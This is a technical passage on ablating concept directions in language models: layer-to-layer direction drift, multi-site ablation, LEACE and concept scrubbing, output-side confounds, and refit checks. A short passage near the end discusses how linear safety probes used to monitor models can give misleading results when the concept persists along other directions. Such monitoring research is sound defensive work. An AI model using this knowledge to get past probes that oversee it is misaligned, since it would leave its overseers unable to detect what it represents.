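The toy model assumes that each ablation removes the entire signal. That may be true if the researcher computes a new direction at every ablated layer, but a direction from one layer can miss much of the signal at the next.

In Henry's corpus, the difference-in-means directions at the first and last layers of a region have a mean cosine of only 0.285. For 15.4% of the 493 concept-model pairs, the cosine is below 0.1, so the two directions are almost at right angles. Noise explains little of this, since the split-half cosine was usually about 0.97, although Henry ran that check at the layers with the strongest separation, and directions at the start of a region are probably noisier. The 0.285 also depends on how the method divides the model into regions, because directions can change more across a wide region than a narrow one.

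The change in direction over a single layer is more useful for choosing how many layers to ablate. Henry compared the direction at the end of each region with the direction at its handoff layer and found a mean cosine of 0.906. That mean includes regions that end at the final layer, where the direction is compared with itself and the cosine is always 1. The mean for the other 598 regions is 0.828.

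As with a noisy direction, deleting an old direction that has a cosine of c with the new one leaves this share of the distance between the class averages:

√(1 − c²)

At c = 0.828, the ablation leaves 56% of the distance, even though the two directions look similar. The table applies the same formula to other cosines.

| Cosine between the deleted direction and the layer's own | Distance between class averages left |
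|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.828 | 56% |
| 0.62 | 78% |
| 0.41 | 91% |
| 0.12 | 99% |

The cosine of 0.62 corresponds to the largest one-layer change within a concept-model pair, averaged over all of Henry's pairs. The last two rows are for concepts whose separation peaks at two depths. In *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry compared the directions at the shallow and deep peaks in 34 such cases across six concepts. The average cosine for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41. A direction from the shallow peak would therefore remove almost none of the distance at the deep peak, which is a good reason to use a separate direction for each region.

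A direction can change this much in one layer because each layer adds its update to the residual stream rather than replacing what is there. Suppose the class averages differ by (4, 0) before a layer, and the layer's update adds a difference of (0, 2.7). The new difference is (4, 2.7), and its cosine with the old one is 0.83. Ablating the old direction from this layer's output removes the 4 but leaves the 2.7.

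Ablation removes less at each later layer if one keeps using the same direction. If the direction turns by the same angle at each layer, each time toward a new dimension, its cosine with the original falls to 0.69 after two layers and 0.57 after three. Ablating the original direction then leaves 73% and 82% of the distance. A three-layer ablation with a fixed direction can therefore be much weaker than one that uses each layer's own direction. It also tests a different claim, namely how much the model depends on that direction over three layers rather than how much it depends on the class difference at each of them.

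Henry describes a small steering pilot that supports the same conclusion. Among single-layer interventions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steering with a fixed sentiment direction worked best in the shallow and middle regions and had almost no effect in the deep region. Steering with a separate direction at each layer produced the strongest effect of all. The pilot covered only one concept in one model, and nobody had confirmed that the text stayed coherent at the strongest setting.

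### Testing every combination of sites

Henry tested whether ablating all of a concept's regions suppresses it most, using three models: pythia-6.9b, gpt2-xl and Qwen2.5-7B. For every concept with more than one region, Henry ablated every combination of handoff layers. A concept with three regions has seven combinations: three single sites, three pairs and all three together. At each site, Henry ablated that region's direction, computed in the intact model. There were 42 such cases.

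| Model | Cases | Deepest site was the strongest single site | All sites together beat the best single site | Average change from using all sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-6.9b | 15 | 15 | 0 | −10 percentage points |
| gpt2-xl | 11 | 11 | 0 | −9 percentage points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 14 | 13 | +6 percentage points |

Ablation had the strongest effect at the deepest site in 40 of 42 cases. Self-repair alone could produce this result, since Henry measured separation at the final layer, and the deepest handoff layer is that layer or one next to it. The experiment had no control for depth, so it doesn't show that the deepest region holds the most important version of the concept.

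More surprisingly, in pythia-6.9b and gpt2-xl, deleting more directions suppressed separation less. Henry suggests that stale directions may be responsible. Ablating at an early site changes the activations that reach a later site, so the direction computed in the intact model no longer fits them.

For example, suppose that in two dimensions an early layer contributes a class difference of (3, 0), which persists to the final layer, and a later layer adds (0, 4). The final difference in the intact model is then (3, 4), which has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8).

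- Ablating only the early site removes (3, 0) and leaves (0, 4), which is 80% of the original distance.
- Ablating only the late site removes the entire difference, so 0% is left.
- Ablating both first reduces the difference to (0, 4). The stored late direction (0.6, 0.8) no longer matches it, and deleting that direction leaves (−1.92, 1.44). Its length is 2.4, or 48% of the original distance.

Computing the late direction again after the early ablation would give (0, 1), and deleting that would leave nothing.

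Henry's data support part of this explanation. In 37 of the 42 cases, ablating only the shallower sites reduced separation at the deepest handoff layer, so the early ablations changed what arrived there. But the average reduction was largest in Qwen2.5-7B, at 40%, compared with 25% in pythia-6.9b and 15% in gpt2-xl. If stale directions were the whole explanation, one might expect ablating all sites to hurt results most in Qwen2.5-7B, yet that was the only model where it helped. Henry has not yet run the decisive test, which is to recompute each later direction after applying the earlier ablations. Three models are also too few to attribute the difference to architecture.

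By Henry's definition, the deepest site is the final layer, where ablating the layer's own direction should bring the retained percentage to zero. But Henry reports only partial suppression from the best single site. The measured vector may differ from the ablated one, for instance because of the final normalization, but this is a guess. Any such mismatch would also affect the comparison between ablating one site and ablating several.

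### Erasing a concept at every layer

One established method already recomputes the direction after each ablation. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, gave a formula for the smallest change to a set of activations that prevents any linear classifier from predicting a concept better than a constant guess. They then applied it at every layer, a procedure they called concept scrubbing:

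1. Compute the activations at the first layer and fit the eraser to them.
2. Apply the eraser and pass the changed activations to the next layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the activations that this layer produces.
4. Repeat until the last layer.

Each eraser thus accounts for the earlier deletions, which avoids using directions that no longer match the activations. It also removes any information a layer has restored or written along a new direction, as long as a linear classifier can detect it. Belrose and colleagues used concept scrubbing to remove part-of-speech information from LLaMA and Pythia models. This hurt next-token prediction far more than removing random subspaces of the same size, which is evidence that the models relied on this information.

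Scrubbing is a much stronger test of whether a model needs a concept than deleting one direction at one layer. But it makes dozens of small edits whose effects accumulate, and each edit may also remove something unrelated that lies along the erased directions, so a comparison with equally many random edits is essential. The effect has to be measured in the model's output, because the last eraser removes separation at the final layer by design.

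Ablating the same direction at every layer makes the result easier to connect to a particular probe, and a large effect shows that the model's output is sensitive to that direction. Arditi and colleagues' results on refusal show that this can work well. A small effect is ambiguous, because the concept may lie mostly along other directions at the layers that matter.

### When the choice of layer hardly matters

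In some models, a single ablation may work about equally well at many depths. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT families, the concept's direction persisted through the later layers, and ablating it suppressed separation about equally at every layer Henry tried. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma. The data did not support Henry's original prediction that ablation would work best in the middle of a region, where the concept is still forming.

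Henry calls the pattern in the first group redundant encoding, since the same direction is available at many layers. The residual stream carries earlier updates forward, so this can happen without the model storing an independent copy at each layer. Deleting a signal at layer 8 or at layer 20 may therefore have the same effect at the output. In the toy model, this corresponds to a restoration rate near zero.

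The finding is hard to reconcile fully with the test of every combination, in which the deepest site was the strongest in all 26 cases from pythia-6.9b and gpt2-xl. The advantage could have been small, and the sites in that test used different directions. Still, "about equally" should be read as allowing some difference between sites.

It is also unclear why the families differ. The models with redundant encoding are older, so Henry can't separate the effect of the encoding from other changes in how developers build and train models. Henry's directions for Gemma are also unusually noisy. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers partly cancel each other in Gemma and Qwen2 but not in GPT-2. If a layer removes much of what the previous one wrote, fewer signals would persist unchanged and the choice of layer would matter more. This may help explain why the families differ, but no experiment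 has tested the link.

Henry has also not shown that the separation curve predicts which pattern a new model will follow. For now, the practical way to find out is to ablate several layers one at a time, using each layer's own direction, and plot the effect against depth. If the curve is flat, one layer is probably as good as another. If it rises steadily toward the output, self-repair may explain the rise, and a wider ablation will look stronger just because it ends closer to the output.

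## Why ablation near the output can mislead

Even if an ablation has more effect the closer it is to the output, the concept may not matter most in the late layers, because at least six other mechanisms can produce or distort that pattern. Some inflate the apparent effect of a late ablation and others hide it. The direction of the error often depends on whether the researcher measures separation in the residual stream or a change in the model's output.

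### Fewer layers left to respond

A late ablation leaves few layers that could restore the signal, as the toy model of restoration illustrated. This inflates the ablation's effect when separation is measured at the final layer. Henry acknowledges this bias when comparing ablation at the handoff layers with ablation at the separation peaks. A region's handoff layer is never shallower than its peak, so the bias favors ablation at the handoff layer.

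Ablating near the output can understate how much the output depends on a concept, because few layers are left to use the concept. Suppose a model that continues film reviews represents the review's sentiment by layer 10, and layers 15 to 20 use it to add a component that favours "wonderful" as the next word. Deleting the sentiment direction at layer 12 stops those layers from using it, but deleting it at layer 28 leaves the component they have already added, so the model may still write "wonderful". The late ablation would then wrongly suggest that the output doesn't depend on sentiment.

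Attention creates a similar problem across token positions. Only attention moves information between positions, and no attention follows the last layer. Deleting a direction from the last layer's output at the word "boring" in the middle of a review therefore can't change the prediction at the end of the review, even if that prediction depended heavily on the word.

### When ablation and measurement coincide

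A researcher who ablates a direction at the final layer may measure the result in the same vector. If the direction is that vector's own difference-in-means direction, the retained percentage is zero by construction, as explained earlier. This can happen for every concept in Henry's corpus, because Henry measures separation at the final layer, which is always one of the handoff layers.

The same overlap affects a simpler statistic, the cosine between the direction at the end of a region and the direction at its handoff layer. Across a concept's regions, from shallow to deep, the average cosine rises from 0.856 to 0.936, 0.959 and 0.976. Much of this rise comes from regions that end at the final layer, whose cosine is always 1. Without them, Henry finds averages of 0.814, 0.844, 0.863 and 0.905. Directions may still become steadier toward the output, but the last two of these averages come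 from only 47 and 12 regions.

Activation patching has an equivalent problem. Jiang ran Mamba-130M on two inputs with different correct answers, copied the activation at one token from the first run into the second, and measured how much of the gap in the correct answer's logit this closed. Patching at the last of the 24 layers always closed 100% of the gap. No other result was possible, because only the final normalization and the output head come after that layer, and both process each position separately. Jiang uses this value to check the code. Patching one layer earlier closed 97.5% of the gap on Parity and 98.4% on a task about nested brackets. Those results are informative because one more layer still mixed in information from the second run's earlier tokens.

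### Overlap with the unembedding

A direction can also change the output because it overlaps with the unembedding vectors of particular words. Let w_t be the unembedding vector of token t, with the normalization's learned weights folded in, and let s be the number by which the final normalization divides. Apart from a constant, the token's logit is h·w_t / s. If we delete u from the last residual vector and for the moment hold s fixed, then

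change in the logit of t = −(h·u)(u·w_t) / s

Suppose that h·u is 6, s is 2, and the overlap u·w_t is 0.5 for "wonderful" and −0.4 for "dreadful". The deletion then lowers the logit of "wonderful" by 1.5 and raises that of "dreadful" by 1.2. The logit of "wonderful" falls by 2.7 relative to that of "dreadful", which divides the odds of "wonderful" against "dreadful" by about 15.

This change comes from multiplication by a fixed matrix, so it would happen even if no layer had used sentiment to compute anything else. It would also happen in a text that expresses no sentiment, because h·u is rarely zero. In the example from the background section, texts without the concept scored 1.4 on average. The ablation does change the model's choice of words, but if we take that change as evidence that the model reasons with the concept, the overlap makes the effect look larger than it is.

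A researcher can test for this in two steps. First, they compute u·w_t for every token in the vocabulary and compare the largest values with those for random unit directions. If "wonderful", "superb" and "delightful" top the list with values far above the random ones, the direction promotes those words directly. Second, they ablate the direction on reviews and on unrelated prompts, such as recipes or tax instructions, and compare the logit changes with those the formula predicts. If the predictions hold on both, the ablation mostly changes the logits of particular words directly. If the changes on reviews are much larger than predicted, later layers are probably responding to the missing sentiment. The second step is useful only for ablations before the last layer, since the last layer has no layers after it.

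A small test by Henry suggests that the overlap between a concept's direction and the unembedding vectors of related words is often slight. In 34 cases where a concept's separation peaked at two depths, Henry compared the directions at both peaks with the embedding vectors of related words, such as "reliable" and "dubious" for credibility. The cosines were about 0.02 at both depths, roughly the value for random directions. However, the test used input embeddings, which match the unembedding vectors only in models that use one matrix for both. The peaks also usually come before the last few layers, where an overlap would matter most.

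### Rescaling by the final normalization

The formula above held s fixed, but deleting a component shortens the vector and so reduces s. Let p be the share of the vector's squared length that lies along u:

p = (h·u)² / ‖h‖²

By Pythagoras's theorem, the deletion multiplies the vector's length by √(1 − p). Many recent models divide by the root mean square of the vector's entries, which is proportional to its length. What remains after the deletion therefore grows by a factor of

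1 / √(1 − p)

With layer normalization, the same formula applies after subtracting from h and u the mean of each vector's entries, as long as the mean of u's entries is close to zero.

Suppose the residual vector in the example has length 10 and h·u = 6. The direction then accounts for 36% of the squared length, and the factor is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The table shows four tokens through both steps. Neither "table" nor "chair" overlaps with the direction.

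| Token | Logit before | After deleting the direction | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 8.0 | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| dreadful | 4.0 | 5.2 | 6.5 |
| table | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.75 |
| chair | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.25 |

After rescaling, the logit of "wonderful" is slightly higher than it was before the ablation, even though the deleted direction had raised it. A researcher who looked only at that logit would miss the ablation's effect, which still shows in the difference between the logits of "wonderful" and "dreadful", which falls from 4 to 1.6. Rescaling also increases the difference between "table" and "chair" from 2 to 2.5, which raises the odds of "table" over "chair" from about 7 to 1 to about 12 to 1, although this change has nothing to do with sentiment.

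Rescaling affects some measurements less than others. On its own, it doesn't change which logit is highest, so it has little effect on task accuracy when the model always picks the top token. It also scales the distance between the class averages and the scatter within the classes by similar factors, so the separation score changes little. It does change probabilities, logit differences and randomly sampled text.

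The size of the problem depends on p, which takes one line of code to compute. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions accounts for about 0.05% of the squared length, so the factor is only 1.0002. Rescaling can become a problem when the direction overlaps with one of the few coordinates that have very large values. Moving the activation to the midpoint between the classes, as suggested in the previous section, often removes less of the length and so causes less rescaling.

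Ablating at earlier layers also causes rescaling, because most current models normalize the input to each layer's attention and MLP too. But the layers that follow add new components to the vector, which usually reduces the ablation's effect on its final length.

### From concepts to next-token predictions

The late layers may also represent different things from the middle ones. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that language models process text in four overlapping stages. Early layers combine tokens into words and phrases. The next layers build features of the text, later ones turn these features into candidate next tokens, and the last layers sharpen the prediction, partly by removing features that no longer help it.

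Henry similarly describes the late layers as the place where abstract directions give way to structure specific to the vocabulary. If that is right, a late ablation can hide the model's dependence on a concept, because the model has already converted the concept into a preference for certain words. It can also inflate the effect through the overlap described above, because a difference-in-means direction computed in those layers may consist partly of those word preferences.

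Conversion can also lower the separation score without removing the concept. Suppose the class averages are 3 apart and the scatter within the classes is 4, for a score of 0.75. If the last layers add unrelated variation that increases the scatter to 5, the score falls to 0.6 even though the averages are still 3 apart. This is plausible for Henry's data, which come from the last token of each passage. At that position the late layers predict what comes after the passage, which may have little to do with the concept.

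Before running the main analyses, Henry published seven predictions. Prediction 4 was that concepts should lose more separation in the late layers if the words associated with them have similar unembedding vectors, because the model would have to fit these concepts into a crowded part of the vocabulary space. Henry later judged this prediction "Not testable as stated". Henry had assumed that separation rises to one peak and then declines, but concepts had more than two regions on average, so there was no single decline to explain.

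Henry then redefined the decline as the change from a concept's last peak to the final layer. Across 476 concept-model pairs, the final layer kept an average of about 85% of the separation at the last peak. Pairs with more layers after the peak tended to lose more separation, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.265). Similarity between the unembedding vectors of related words had an even weaker correlation with the decline (r = 0.173). That analysis covered only seven concepts in 26 models and used word lists that Henry compiled by hand. Henry treats both results as exploratory and notes that the p-values overstate the evidence because many measurements come from the same models.

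The two correlations correspond to about 7% and 3% of the variation, so they give little support to the idea that preparing the output degrades concepts. A simpler possible explanation for the association with the number of remaining layers is that every layer adds something unrelated to the concept, so more layers add more of it. Some dilution does seem to occur near the output, but these data don't show that the unembedding causes it.

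### Probing one vector and ablating another

The last mechanism is an experimental error described earlier, in which the probed vectors differ from the ablated ones. In GPT-NeoX models such as Pythia, this affects only the last exported entry, which is already normalized, while ablating the last layer's output changes the vector before normalization. In Mamba, Jiang found a mismatch throughout the network, largest at the two ends.

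The mismatch in Pythia is serious because of the normalization's learned weights. Suppose these weights double the first coordinate and halve the second, and ignore the division for simplicity. If the class averages differ by (3, 4) before normalization, they differ by (6, 2) after it. A researcher who computes the direction from the exported vector gets (0.95, 0.32), while the direction in the ablated vector is (0.6, 0.8). The cosine between them is 0.82, so deleting the researcher's direction from the ablated vector leaves 57% of the distance between the class averages, whereas deleting the correct direction would leave none.

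With more uneven weights, a tensor mismatch alone can in principle produce a retained percentage far above 100%, as if the ablation had strengthened the concept. If the weights are 10 and 1, and the class averages differ by (0.1, 1) before normalization, they differ by (1, 1) after it, which has a length of 1.41. Deleting the direction (0.71, 0.71) from the unnormalized vector leaves a difference of (−0.45, 0.45). Normalization turns this into (−4.5, 0.45), which has a length of 4.52, more than three times the original distance.

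Different layer numbering can cause a similar error. A library may list the embedding, the vector before the first layer, as entry 0. Entry 12 is then the output of the twelfth layer, which is layer 11 when counting from 0. Libraries also record Mamba and GPT-NeoX activations at different points relative to each block. Before comparing the two models, Jiang measured which entry held the embedding. Jiang then confirmed the alignment by checking that a probe for the type of the innermost open bracket performed at chance on the first entry.

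Jiang avoids the mismatch by running every probe, ablation and patch through a single piece of code. It uses a hook, a function attached to a layer, to record the residual stream right after that layer. To intervene, it calculates the layer output that would give the residual stream the desired value. A quick check for the normalization error is to multiply the last exported vector by the unembedding matrix. If this reproduces the model's logits without further normalization, the vector is already normalized.

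### Where a probe reads best and where ablation costs most

With the mismatch removed, Jiang measured probe accuracy and the effect of ablation at every layer of three small pretrained models. In the bracket task, the model reads a sequence of two types of nested brackets and reports how many brackets are open at each point, up to ten. Jiang fine-tuned each model on this task four times with different random seeds. At each layer, Jiang then deleted the direction of that layer's own probe and measured how much task accuracy fell, on a scale where 100 points means a fall to chance.

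| Model | Layers | Best layer for the probe | Probe accuracy there | Drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0–11 | 11 | 98.8% | 18.6 points | 7 | 30.2 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0–23 | 22 | 98.8% | 3.8 points | 9 | 21.2 points |
| Mamba-130M | 0–23 | 23 | 99.0% | 0.67 points | 19 | 46.3 points |

In all three models, the probe worked best at or near the last layer, but ablation lowered the model's performance most at an earlier one. This is clearest in Mamba, where the drop from ablation shrank from 46.3 points to 0.67 over the last four layers while the probe's accuracy rose to its maximum. A researcher who ablated only where the probe was most accurate would have concluded that the direction hardly mattered to Mamba. Deleting random directions at the layers with the largest drops had a much smaller effect. In Pythia-160M, for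 example, it lowered performance by 0.4 points at layer 7.

The evidence is weaker for the Pythia models. With four seeds each, the largest drops had standard deviations of 19.0 points in Pythia-160M and 23.0 in Pythia-410M. In Pythia-160M, the last layer's drop of 18.6 points is within one standard deviation of the largest drop, 30.2 points, so the ranking of the two layers could easily change with more seeds. The pattern is also limited to the bracket task. On Parity and a third task, composing permutations, both peaks in Pythia-160M fell at layer 11, with drops below 4 points.

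An earlier analysis by Jiang suggested that deleting the probe's direction did little damage at any layer of pretrained Mamba. Jiang attributes that result to the tensor mismatch, because the ablation acted on a vector that the probe had not been trained on. Pretrained Mamba turned out to have the largest drop of the three models, which the mismatch had hidden.

The output can still depend on what is stored at Mamba's last layer, even though ablation there causes only a small drop. In the patching experiment, the activation one layer earlier almost completely determined the answer. The output head has a separate set of weights for each of the eleven possible answers, so it can use many directions at once. If one is deleted, the rest may be enough for the right answer to score highest.

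These results differ from those of the experiment in the previous section, in which ablating the deepest site had the strongest effect in 40 of 42 cases, but neither refutes the other because the two studies used different models, concepts, tasks and measures. Henry measured separation at the final layer, which favours late ablations. Jiang measured task accuracy, which may not fall when a late ablation removes a concept that the model has already used.

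### When ablation raised separation in GPT-2

Henry found that ablation at the handoff layers raised the separation score at the final layer, the opposite of the intended effect, for 12 of 17 concepts in gpt2 and 10 of 17 in gpt2-medium. This happened for no concept in the other 27 models.

Henry suggests that late ablation in gpt2 may interfere with computations that prepare the output, but the number of layers alone can't explain the pattern. Pythia-160m and opt-125m have 12 layers, like gpt2, and neither is affected. Gpt2-medium, which is affected, has 24 layers, as does the unaffected pythia-410m. Henry therefore attributes the anomaly to the GPT-2 family, without settling on a mechanism. That description is too broad, since the family's two larger models, gpt2-large and gpt2-xl, show no such cases.

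One possible explanation is the variance effect described earlier, in which ablation removes more of the scatter within classes than of the distance between them. But this cannot be the full explanation if Henry deleted the final layer's own difference-in-means direction and measured separation in the same vector, because the score would then be zero.

This situation seems to have arisen in Henry's experiments. For 11 of gpt2's 17 concepts, even the shallowest handoff layer had a relative depth (its index divided by the number of layers) above 0.85, so it must have been the last of the model's 12 layers. Ablation raised separation for 12 of the 17 concepts, so at least six must belong to both groups, assuming that Henry used the same regions for both counts. For those six, only the final layer was ablated, so the retained percentage should have been 0%, but it was above 100%. The ablated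 vector, the measured vector and the vector that supplied the direction were therefore probably not all the same.

This makes a tensor mismatch the more promising explanation. Henry describes the recorded activations as the full output of each layer. They may come from the library's list of hidden states, since Henry warns that anyone repeating the work with that list must drop its first entry. If the list's last entry is normalized for GPT-2, as it is for Pythia, Henry may have computed the final direction and measured separation after normalization but deleted the direction before it. The example with weights of 10 and 1 shows how this mismatch could raise the measured distance.

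The same mismatch could cause the anomaly in some models but not others, because the size and sign of the error depend on how unevenly each model's learned weights stretch the coordinates. This could be why none of the Pythia models shows the anomaly, although they would have the mismatch too. A mismatch would also explain why even the best single site only partly suppressed separation in the three models from the previous section. Finally, it would make the direction at the final layer look unlike those at earlier layers. This is consistent with gpt2 and gpt2-medium having the lowest average cosines in the corpus between the first and last directions of a region, at 0.103 and 0.104.

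An off-by-one error in the layer numbering could produce a similar pattern, because it would matter most where directions change fastest between layers. Directions change quickly in gpt2 and gpt2-medium, but about as quickly in pythia-70m, where Henry found no increase for any concept.

Nobody has tested any of these explanations. One could test them by repeating the gpt2 ablations with a hook on the last layer, so that the direction, the deletion and the measurement all use the unnormalized vector. If the retained percentage falls to zero for the concepts with a single region, the anomaly came from the mismatch. If it stays above 100%, measuring the scatter and the distance between the class averages separately would show which of them the ablation changed.

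## Checking whether the ablation removed the concept

Using the same vector for the probe and the ablation ensures that the researcher deletes the intended direction. But the concept may remain, because a layer can represent it along many directions and a probe needs only one of them. Jiang therefore recommends a refit check before interpreting an ablation result.

### The refit check

The check costs one extra probe fit:

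1. Train a probe on a layer's activations and record its accuracy on held-out examples.
2. Delete the probe's direction from all of these activations.
3. Train a new probe from scratch on the ablated training examples, with the same settings.
4. Score the new probe on the ablated held-out examples.

If the new probe is as accurate as the old one, a linear classifier can still detect the concept. The old probe can't be used for this check because, after the ablation, it gives every text the same score.

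Jiang illustrates the problem with two coordinates. Suppose a label y is either +1 or −1 and the model stores it twice, so that h = (y, y). If the probe uses only the first coordinate, deleting its direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can recover the label from the second coordinate without error. Task accuracy collapses if the later layers use the first copy, but stays the same if they use the second.

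In a third possible case, later layers add the two copies, so deleting one reduces the sum from 2y to y. The sign is still right, so accuracy may not change even though the model was using the deleted copy.

In the first case, the large drop shows that later layers depend on one copy of the label. It doesn't show whether the model could solve the task without the label, because the label was never fully removed. In the other two cases, the model relies on the label throughout, but the drop of zero makes the label look unused.

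Jiang found both patterns in small four-layer models with 128-dimensional activations. The architectures were a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2 and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Each learned Parity, the bracket task and S₃, which requires tracking the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects. Jiang trained 60 models in total, using four random seeds for each combination of architecture and task.

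A probe refitted after the ablation came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of the 60 models. The two exceptions were both Mamba models on Parity, and only one differed substantially. In the transformer's first layer, probe accuracy for bracket depth was 1.000 both before the ablation and after refitting, and in Mamba's last layer, accuracy for parity went from 0.987 to 0.988. Yet deleting the direction reduced task accuracy on brackets by close to a third, compared with 0 to 4.9% on Parity and S₃.

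A probe for K classes has one weight vector per class. Only the differences between these vectors affect its answer, so it uses at most K − 1 directions, which together form its row space. Deleting the whole row space didn't stop a new probe from recovering either. This is stronger evidence for brackets, where the row space has ten directions, and for S₃, where it has five. Parity has two classes, so its row space is the single direction that Jiang had already deleted.

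The same thing happens in larger models. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained probes to identify which of eleven languages a mathematics problem was in, using four models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed ten directions from the eleven languages' average activations on one set of problems, then deleted those directions from the activations for another set. In three models, the original probe's accuracy fell to between 24% and 36% at the layers they singled out. In the fourth, it stayed at 94.6%. Probes retrained after the deletion scored above 99.7% in every setting.

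Punglia and colleagues also deleted the directions of greatest overall variance, which they had found without using language labels. This disrupted the original probe in the same three models, while deleting random directions left its accuracy at 100%. A drop in the original probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the language information is gone or that the deleted directions were specific to language. Shrinking a component without removing it erases no information, because a new probe can compensate with larger weights.

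How much of the concept survives ablation can also depend on the layer. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of truth probes, removing one direction left the label fully decodable. Removing two, four or eight directions reduced decodability to about 0.6 at layer 32 but left it between 0.91 and 1.00 at layer 24.

These results matter for proposals to use ablation as a routine test of safety monitors. The post *a necessity check for linear safety probes* adds ablation as a third test, after detection and steering. The test raises an alarm if the confidence interval for the effect includes zero, which happened in 5 of 22 cases. Without refitting the probe after ablation, we can't tell whether an alarm means that the model ignores the concept or that it also reads the concept elsewhere.

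### Deleting directions until no linear probe works

If one deletion isn't enough, a researcher can keep going. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection, and Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used it in their experiments on BERT:

1. Fit a probe to the activations at one layer.
2. Project out its direction.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains.
4. Repeat until no linear probe does better than chance, or until a preset limit.
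5. Delete all the collected directions while the model runs, and measure task accuracy.
6. Delete a random subspace of the same dimension at the same layer, and compare.

In the two-coordinate example, the first round removes one copy of the label and the second removes the other. Real cases take many more rounds, so the random comparison is especially important.

Jiang uses the same measure as in the layer sweeps, the relative drop in task accuracy, written here so that 1 means accuracy fell to chance. The table gives some of the results, averaged over four seeds, with a limit of 100 directions.

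| Task and model | Layer (0–3) | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy afterwards (chance) | Relative drop | Drop from random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 3 | 96 | 0.656 (0.5) | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, LSTM | 3 | 100 | 0.859 (0.5) | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba | 3 | 72 | 0.512 (0.5) | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| S₃, transformer | 3 | 96 | 0.194 (0.167) | 0.968 | 0.039 |
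| Brackets, transformer | 0 | 100 | 0.314 (0.091) | 0.932 | 0.586 |

On Parity and S₃, the relative drop was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture. Ablating random subspaces of the same size caused a drop of at most 0.039. Ablating one direction had produced near-zero drops, which suggested that these models hardly used the label, but Jiang concludes that those results were due to the method. The size of the gap between the single-direction and subspace results is less certain, because an appendix gives larger single-direction drops on Parity (19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer) and Jiang doesn't explain the discrepancy.

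A more basic problem is that nearly all of the Parity and S₃ erasures took place at the last layer, where only the final normalization and the output head remain. The head has to predict the same label as the probe, and it is normally a linear classifier too. If no linear classifier can recover the label there, the head can hardly do so either. A successful erasure therefore almost inevitably causes a large drop. The drop confirms that deleting one direction had missed most of the label, but it provides little evidence about how the model computes the answer.

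Mamba on Parity is the exception among the ten. In one seed, deleting 23 directions brought a new probe down to 0.514, close to the chance level of 0.5, but the model still solved the task as well as before. Because this was the last layer, the output head must have used something that the new probe missed. The final normalization might have exposed a nonlinear trace, for example in the vector's length, or the new probe may have failed to find a weak linear signal. Training settings alone can cause such a failure. When Jiang penalized large weights too heavily, probe accuracy at one layer fell from 0.978 to 0.418.

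The LSTM shows the opposite problem. After 100 deletions, a new probe could still predict parity with 86% accuracy, but the model had lost almost all of its ability to do the task. The model clearly depended on the deleted directions, but by the standard of the refit check, this does not test whether it needed the label, because much of the label was still readable.

The bracket results are more informative about the computation, since the transformer has three more layers after layer 0 in which it could have recomputed the depth. But 100 directions are most of a 128-dimensional space, and deleting a random subspace of that size caused a drop of 0.586. Jiang therefore compares the models at 32 directions, where the transformer's relative drop was 0.83, against 0.04 for random directions. The drops were 0.56 for Mamba and 0.67 for Mamba-2, against 0.03 or less for random directions. The evidence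 is weaker for LSTM and GRU, where deleting 32 random directions caused drops of 0.28 and 0.14.

For the pretrained models, Jiang raised the limit to 256 directions. On Parity, the relative drop was 0.71 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 for Mamba-130M, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random subspaces. These erasures were also in the last few layers. The results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba. On brackets, deleting random subspaces from Pythia caused a drop of 0.418, because 256 directions make up a third of its 768-dimensional activations.

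Only 4 of the 16 erasure runs on pretrained models reached chance before the limit, so Jiang treats the drops as lower bounds on those that full erasure would cause. In the small models, at least one seed hit the limit in 12 of the 15 combinations. Researchers who report a drop after incomplete erasure should report the new probe's remaining accuracy alongside it.

Even when the ablated subspace is small, the effect of removing it needs to be compared with that of removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the probe's ten-dimensional row space from Pythia-160M lowered performance on brackets by up to 46.4%, but removing ten random directions lowered it by up to 12.9%. For pretrained Mamba on Parity, removing the probe's direction did no more damage than removing a random one at 22 of 24 layers.

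A label can survive ablation in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose one class consists of the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the other of (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0) and no straight line separates them, but the product of the two coordinates is 1 for the first class and −1 for the second. Jiang found that small neural-network probes did at most 0.75 percentage points better than linear ones on intact activations at the key layers, but that comparison doesn't cover what remains after erasure. Researchers have tried to block nonlinear probes as well, but Jiang notes that protection against one type did not carry over to another.

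### Erasing the concept in one step

Researchers can also apply LEACE, the eraser from the concept-scrubbing procedure, at a single layer, where its formula replaces the repeated fitting. For a concept with two classes, let δ = m₊ − m₋ be the difference between the class averages, μ the average of all activations and Σ their covariance matrix. The edit is

h' = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction estimates how much of the concept an activation contains. It uses the direction Σ⁻¹δ, which gives less weight to directions with a lot of unrelated variation. The formula then subtracts that amount along δ. Ordinary directional ablation uses the same direction to estimate the amount and to subtract it.

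The earlier sycophancy example shows the difference. Its activations had the form (s + n, n), where s is the sycophancy signal and n is unrelated variation.

- Deleting the logistic-regression direction leaves half of s in each coordinate. Iterative nullspace projection then needs a second round, which deletes everything that is left.
- Deleting the difference-in-means direction leaves (0, n). The signal is gone, but so is the unrelated variation in the first coordinate.
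- LEACE leaves (n, n) if s averages zero. It removes the signal and nothing else.

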